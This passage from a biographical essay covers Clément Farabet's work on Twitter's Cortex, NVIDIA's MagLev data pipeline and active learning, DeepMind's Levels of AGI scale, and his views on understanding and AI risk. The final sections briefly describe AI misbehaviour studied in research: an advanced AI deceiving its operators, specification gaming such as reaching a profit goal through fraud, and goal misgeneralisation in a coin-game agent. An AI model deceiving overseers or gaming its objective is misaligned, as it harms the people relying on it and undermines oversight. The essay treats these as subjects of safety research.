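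Farabet later said that Twitter "fundamentally lacked technical leadership and vision" about what to do next, and that Cortex was "like a side product". But when Twitter bought the image-processing start-up Magic Pony in 2016 and added its team to Cortex, it publicly described machine learning as "increasingly at the core of everything we build". An acquisition announcement is a poor guide to how a company is run, but this one shows that Twitter was still spending money on the group.

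The departures are consistent with Farabet's complaint but don't prove it. All five people who left in November came from a single acquired start-up, and large technology companies were competing hard for people like them. Google, for example, hired Larochelle to run a new AI group in Montreal. "Side product" may also mean only that Twitter sold advertising, whereas AI platforms were close to NVIDIA's main business.

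### MagLev and Software 2.0

Farabet expected to build an AI platform for NVIDIA's customers, but NVIDIA soon needed one more urgently for its own projects, especially self-driving cars. He went back to building internal infrastructure. The result was MagLev, the platform on which NVIDIA developed its driving networks.

The scale of the data made this a job in itself. NVIDIA's *Shifting Paradigms, Not Gears* estimates that 50 cars driving six hours a day produce about 1.6 petabytes of sensor data daily, or more than 5,000 gigabytes per car per hour. People can label only a tiny part of this data, most of which shows ordinary driving that the networks already handle.

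MagLev supports a loop in which cars collect recordings, engineers select the useful parts, people label them, and the network trains on the result. Engineers then test the network on recordings and in simulation, and the failures they find determine what to select next. If a network misses cyclists at night, the next round needs more recordings of cyclists at night. According to NVIDIA's *Step Inside Our AI Garage*, engineers must be able to trace a fault to its source and run the same scenario repeatedly to check the network's performance.

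Farabet called this work "Software 2.0" in the title of his November 2022 farewell post, *Wrapping up my journey scaling Software 2.0 development for AV* (autonomous vehicles). The term comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares training to compiling in a passage that Willison (2022) quotes. A compiler turns code that people wrote into a working program, while in Software 2.0 the source code is mostly a dataset, which training turns into a network. Programmers then spend most of their time improving the data. On this view, MagLev was the equivalent of the tools that programmers use to edit, build and test code.

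His other main project was RAPIDS, a set of open-source programs that use GPUs for ordinary data analysis, such as sorting and combining large tables. He told LDV that the team ran it like a start-up.

### Letting the network choose its data

Active learning automates the selection step in the loop. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues tested it at NVIDIA in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (2020). Farabet is ninth of ten authors, so he probably contributed mainly by leading the group that made the work possible.

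The system trains several detectors separately on the same labelled images. For each patch of a new image, every detector estimates the probability $p$ that an object such as a bicycle is centred there. The uncertainty of one estimate is its entropy $H$, the measure that the scene-parsing method used to choose segments, here with two categories, "object" and "no object". The system then scores the patch by how much the detectors disagree:

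$$MI = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} H(p_e)$$

where $n$ is the number of detectors, $p_e$ the estimate from detector $e$, and $\bar p$ the average estimate.

If two detectors both give a probability of 0.5, the score is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each prediction is fairly certain, so the score is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. In the first case, the patch may be too blurred for anyone to tell what it shows, and a label might improve the network little. In the second, a label would show which detector is wrong. An image's score is the highest score of any patch in it, and people label the images with the highest scores.

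The team first tested active learning on about 850,000 images that already had labels. They trained on 100,000 random images and then added 200,000 at a time. They measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. At 300,000 images, active learning scored 70.9 and random selection 67.7. Training on the entire collection scored only 69.0, even though it included every image active learning had chosen. The likely reason is that difficult and rare objects made up a larger share of the smaller set.

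By 700,000 images, the lead over random selection had shrunk to 0.3 points, because few images were left to choose from. A version that could also repeat difficult images it had already used scored much higher, at 73.2, and needed labels for only 402,000 different images. The paper gives this as 42% of the labels that random selection needed, but 402,000 out of 700,000 is 57%, so 42% must be roughly the reduction.

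The second experiment was closer to real development. The training data for NVIDIA's existing detector included few people or bicycles at night. From 2 million unlabelled night images, the active-learning system chose 19,000 and human experts chose another 19,000. The team held back a tenth of each set for testing, trained one model with each selection, and repeated the process with three different splits. The table gives the percentage gains over the existing detector.

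| Object | Test images | Experts' selection | Active learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | From both sets | +1.36 | +5.94 |
| | From the experts' set | +2.28 | +3.18 |
| Person | From both sets | +0.74 | +3.28 |
| | From the experts' set | +1.28 | +1.35 |
| Car | From both sets | +0.62 | +1.07 |
| | From the experts' set | +0.58 | +0.28 |

Haussmann and colleagues emphasise the results on both sets, where active learning's gains for bicycles and people were more than four times as large. Those results probably overstate its advantage, because many of the test images came from the active-learning selection and so resembled its model's training data. The experts' images have the opposite bias, and on them active learning was clearly ahead only for bicycles. A random sample of night driving would have been a fairer test.

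Even the less favourable results are useful. The system did at least as well as the experts on people and bicycles, the intended targets, without anyone having to search through the recordings. The two methods' labelling costs were within 5% of each other. The experts also tended to pick many similar frames from the same video, which wastes labels.

### The self-driving forecast

In 2023 Farabet told LDV that the field of self-driving cars had moved "way slower than anticipated". He said Waymo and Cruise had solved the problem in limited areas of Phoenix and San Francisco, using expensive sensors and maps made in advance. He thought reaching every other neighbourhood in the world would probably take more than a decade. In the meantime, he expected researchers to develop general models of the visual world that could make the job easier.

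General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, while Waymo had expanded to Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta by late 2025. Waymo's progress is faster than Farabet's description of the cost as "insane" might suggest. NVIDIA is moving more gradually and plans to offer its software first as driver assistance and later at much higher levels of autonomy. Turing Post describes a test ride through San Francisco in a Mercedes-Benz running that software.

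In late 2026 robotaxis still operate only in selected cities, so Farabet's forecast still looks right. It was also fairly safe, because robotaxis could become common in most large cities well before 2033 without meeting his standard of "every other neighbourhood in the world".

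## Google DeepMind, the Levels of AGI and Farabet's views on AI

Farabet told LDV that he left NVIDIA to get closer to products again and to see how artificial general intelligence (AGI) was coming together. AGI is roughly AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. He started a dataset company during his break and expected it to be his next job.

The idea followed naturally from MagLev. Farabet wanted software to take over the whole process of building datasets, including studying a model's failures and deciding what to do next. He called creating datasets "the most impactful thing" in training good AI. He didn't name the company or describe a product in the interview, so the company probably never got far.

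Farabet then talked to his friend Demis Hassabis, who quickly convinced him that DeepMind had the right technology and was about to build something greater. Farabet recalls working for Hassabis as a doctoral student, which fits DeepMind's start in 2010, but his own account is the only evidence for it.

Google's podcast, People of AI (2025), introduced Clément Farabet that July as vice president of research at DeepMind. By March 2026 his website gave his title as "VP of AI Engineering" and said he was building software for designing and scaling AI. That could be a new job or a new name for the old one. His team worked on the Gemini Live API, which lets outside programmers build applications that converse with Google's Gemini models in real time and can see through a camera or share a screen. He also lists Gemini 2.0, which he describes as an intense year-long effort, and Gemma 2, a model that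 anyone can download. He writes "we launched" of both, so his own part in them is unclear.

In August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who wrote Torch7 with Farabet and Collobert, took over the day-to-day running of DeepMind, and Hassabis became its chair. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) told staff about the changes in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

### A scale in place of a finishing line

People use "AGI" to mean very different things. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could attempt so many kinds of task. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2024), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues compared nine definitions and proposed a scale that could accommodate most of them.

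"Levels of AGI" first appeared in November 2023. Farabet is the seventh of its eight authors, and the September 2025 version misspells his name as "Farbaret". The paper is good evidence of views he was willing to put his name to, but it doesn't show which ideas were his.

The scale grades both performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks it does that well. From Level 2 upwards, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, such as those who are literate and fluent in English when the task is writing in English.

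| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
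| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues originally called Level 4 "Virtuoso" but renamed it "Exceptional" in the 2025 version, following *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025).

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, ChatGPT was Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programming. At most others, including mathematics and getting facts right, it was only Emerging, so its overall rating was Level 1, "Emerging AGI". This is a smaller claim than the name suggests, because Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches what most people had meant by AGI, and they said no public system had reached it. The rating dates from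 2023, and the best models have improved greatly since, particularly in mathematics.

The scale doesn't require physical skills for AGI, although being able to cook, for example, would make a system more general. Learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help are essential. A system can also count as AGI without being deployed, because laws or public opinion might keep a capable machine out of use.

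Morris and colleagues grade autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI acts as an independent agent. The levels in between are tool, consultant, collaborator and expert. Better capabilities make more autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. A hospital could use a system with Expert-level capabilities only as a consultant that answers doctors' questions.

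*Levels of AGI* predicted that full autonomy would become practical at around Level 4. Companies have moved faster than that. In May 2026, Hassabis said of AI agents that "we can see agents really happening now" (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). The paper defines full autonomy strictly, requiring an agent to act as people intend without constant supervision and to know when to consult them. Today's agents may well fall short of this. If so, companies are giving AI systems freedom before the systems have met the paper's conditions for it, and the scale cannot prevent this.

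### The missing test

The biggest weakness of the 2023 scale is that nobody can apply it exactly. Morris and colleagues supplied no benchmark of standard tasks and no rule for how many tasks a system must pass. They thought it would have to pass a very high share, but probably not all of them.

Two laboratories could agree on every score and still rate a model differently, depending on what they take "most" to mean. Suppose a benchmark had ten tasks and a model was Competent at seven and Emerging at three. The model would be Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging AGI if it means 90%.

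DeepMind's answer, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Morris and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, worked on both papers, but Farabet isn't an author of the new one.

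The procedure has three steps:

1. Testers give the AI a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the AI can't have seen the answers in training, and outsiders should check them.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. Testers work out what percentage of the people the AI beats on each faculty.

The result is a profile of ten percentages, which shows a low score in memory even when the score in reasoning is high. This is an improvement on an undefined "most tasks". Burnell and colleagues say a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, but they don't say it would be AGI. They want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, even about a system at the 99th percentile on all ten.

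The new percentages also don't convert into the old levels, because the comparison group has changed from adults skilled at the task to a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. If 100 out of 1,000 such adults are skilled at a task, an AI that beats the other 900 and 20 of the skilled adults has beaten 92% of the sample. On the 2023 scale, it has beaten only 20% of the comparison group, which is too low even for Competent.

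Much of the test doesn't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and their example profiles describe hypothetical systems. DeepMind is working with academics to build the missing tests.

DeepMind's leaders have since become more confident about timing. In May 2026 Hassabis told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 a possibility. In his August message to staff he called it "close at hand". *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a forecast of two to three years, or about 2028 or 2029. In September DeepMind opened an institute to study what should follow AGI, from safety to sharing the gains from economic growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). These forecasts come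 from people who know the unreleased models well but also have a product to promote, and none is based on a published score from the new framework.

Farabet has been more reserved about timelines. In 2023 he said he generally didn't comment on them, and told LDV that exploring the remaining problems might take three, five or ten years. On his website he describes the goal as systems that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, act on their own and learn to improve further, but he gives no date.

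### What understanding requires

Farabet gave his fullest public account of machine intelligence in a September 2023 episode of the podcast Theory and Practice. The setting was friendly, since the podcast is produced by GV, an investment firm owned by Google's parent company, and one of the two hosts was Alex Wiltschko, who had built torch-autograd with Farabet at Twitter.

Farabet said that a machine needs at least four things in order to make judgements:

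- a predictive model of its surroundings
- a memory for what has happened and what it intends to do
- reasoning, which means comparing possible futures and choosing the best
- the ability to act

Farabet distinguishes prediction from reasoning. A predictive model learns only by observation, for instance that vehicles stop when the light turns red. A machine that reasons also considers the actions it could take and assigns a value to each outcome.

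Suppose a self-driving car's predictive model gives a 10% chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. Driving on is worth +1 for the time saved if the pedestrian stays put, and −1,000 if the pedestrian steps out, so its average value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −99.1. Braking takes a little extra time whatever the pedestrian does, so it is worth −2. The car brakes because −2 is the higher value. These values come from the reward function, the measure of success that a learning system is trained to maximise.

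A self-driving car has to predict even what is happening now, because its sensor data arrives late. Farabet estimated that sensors take 30 to 300 milliseconds to deliver data, and that the car's last observation may be half a second old by the time the computer has decided to steer. People have the same problem on a smaller scale. If you close your eyes for five seconds on a busy street, you can still picture the cars moving. When you open them, any difference from what you pictured is a surprise, and he thinks surprise drives learning.

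Farabet considered memory unsolved. An ordinary program stores an item and retrieves exactly that item, but a neural network spreads the information through its weights, where it is much fuzzier. He also doubted that parts such as perception and prediction could be built separately, although he used to think that a perception system could come first, with prediction added on top. His scene parser was such a perception system, labelling one image at a time without predicting the next.

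Farabet expected successful machines to be hybrids. Neural networks would turn messy sensor data into a clean description of the world, and conventional algorithms, such as those for route-finding, would do the rest. His own scene-parsing method gives some reason to doubt this, because it was also a hybrid and later researchers got better results by dropping its hand-designed part.

Above all, he wanted such machines to be scientifically creative. No person today can master genomics, physics and every other field at once. Many copies of a machine that could, exchanging ideas far faster than people can talk, might find connections that people miss. He talked of creating an Einstein, and then "an Einstein times 10 times 100". But he expected the physical world to limit the pace, because a machine trying to achieve nuclear fusion would still have to run experiments.

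### The Chinese Room

The hosts asked whether any of this would amount to real understanding. They started from the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room. Someone outside passes Chinese characters under the door, and the person inside follows a rulebook to choose which characters to send back. The replies would convince a Chinese speaker, but the person in the room understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows rules for handling symbols, doesn't understand anything just by running a program.

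The hosts gave two standard objections. One is that even if the person doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of person and rulebook does. The other is that the person could leave the room, see and taste apples, and connect the Chinese symbol with the fruit. Searle replied to the second objection that a camera only gives a computer more symbols, like extra cards pushed under the door.

Farabet's reply was closest to the second objection. He said a machine can turn a word such as "banana" into an internal representation and use it to reason about bananas, write about them and recognise one in three-dimensional space. He argued that language models had developed an "almost grounded view" of such concepts from text alone, and that training on images and other data would give them internal models much like ours. He saw no fundamental difference between machines and biological systems. The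 hardware differs, he said, but a machine could look exactly like a person at the level of thought.

This doesn't really answer Searle, who would call the images more cards. Farabet also said that such a machine would give very human-like answers if questioned, but Searle already assumes perfect answers in the Chinese Room. Farabet's better argument is the internal model. A rulebook that paired each question with an answer would have no picture of the world, no memory and no way to compare futures, so it would fail his requirements. But Searle's argument also covers programs that have all of these. They disagree about whether the right internal organisation is enough for understanding or whether something about biology is also necessary, and Farabet offered a conviction on that point more than an argument. He admitted as much, saying "maybe that's us computer scientists being extremely naive"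 about biology, and that he was "hopeful" Searle was wrong.

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues avoid the dispute by judging systems on their capabilities, not their processes, so a system could qualify as AGI without being conscious or thinking as people do. Farabet's four requirements are all about processes. He could consistently hold both views, since a person can have a theory of how to build AGI and still want to test for it only by results. If a system reached Level 3 without recognisable memory or planning, it would still count as AGI under the paper's definition, but Farabet's theory of how to build AGI would be wrong.

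### "Doomerism" and risk

In the same podcast Farabet said "I sort of hate this whole, like, doomerism movement". "Doomer" is a mostly unfriendly word for people who think AI could well destroy humanity. Farabet raised the subject himself while answering a question about what the next five years would bring. He was explaining that the field wasn't trying to reproduce humans and that he wanted machines that surpass people at particular things, such as finding cures for cancer. He moved straight on without arguing against any particular risk.

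Two months later he co-authored a paper that takes extreme risks seriously. Morris and colleagues write that concerns about existential risk are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where an AI that outperforms its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. Below Expert level, they expect most danger to come from people misusing AI, while at Expert level they expect economic disruption and job losses. They also warn that the order in which an AI gains skills matters, since a system that became good at chemical engineering before ethics could be dangerous.

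In 2023 Farabet told LDV that nobody could deploy a language model where safety was critical, because the models sometimes produced "bullshit" and the user wouldn't know. Someone can have this concern about reliability and still think human extinction very unlikely. His public remarks show at most that he disliked the movement's outlook in 2023 and accepted, at least as a co-author, that extreme risks could arise later.

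### Can people fully specify what a machine wants?

Farabet's most important claim for safety is that designers "can completely specify" a machine's reward function, because a machine doesn't need to reproduce or enjoy food. He said on the podcast that biology did a mediocre job with people's reward function, since they drink and smoke because the next few hours of pleasure outweigh long-term survival.

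Designers can choose the reward, as he says, but it is much harder to choose one that captures what they want. One of the nine definitions that Morris and colleagues reviewed is a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. The goal is clearly specified, since anyone can check the bank balance. Morris and colleagues object that aiming only at profit could create alignment risks, meaning that the AI might pursue the goal in ways nobody wanted. For instance, an AI that made the money through fraud would pass the test unless the rules excluded it.

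Shah, Irpan and colleagues call this kind of failure specification gaming. They distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit the training examples. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, even though the reward was still for reaching the coin.

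That second failure is the more serious problem for Farabet's claim, because a perfect reward function wouldn't prevent it. In DeepMind's 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues say researchers have to measure a system's "propensities", such as its willingness to take risks and how well it is aligned with human values, separately from its abilities. Those measurements would be unnecessary if specifying the reward determined how a system behaves.

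Farabet was more modest later in the same answer. He said that designers would want to specify "fairly clearly" what their systems optimise for, that different machines would need different rewards, and that the field would get better at it over time. It is reasonable to predict that people will have more control over a machine's goals than evolution gave them over their own. But "completely" was too strong, because researchers were still developing the methods.
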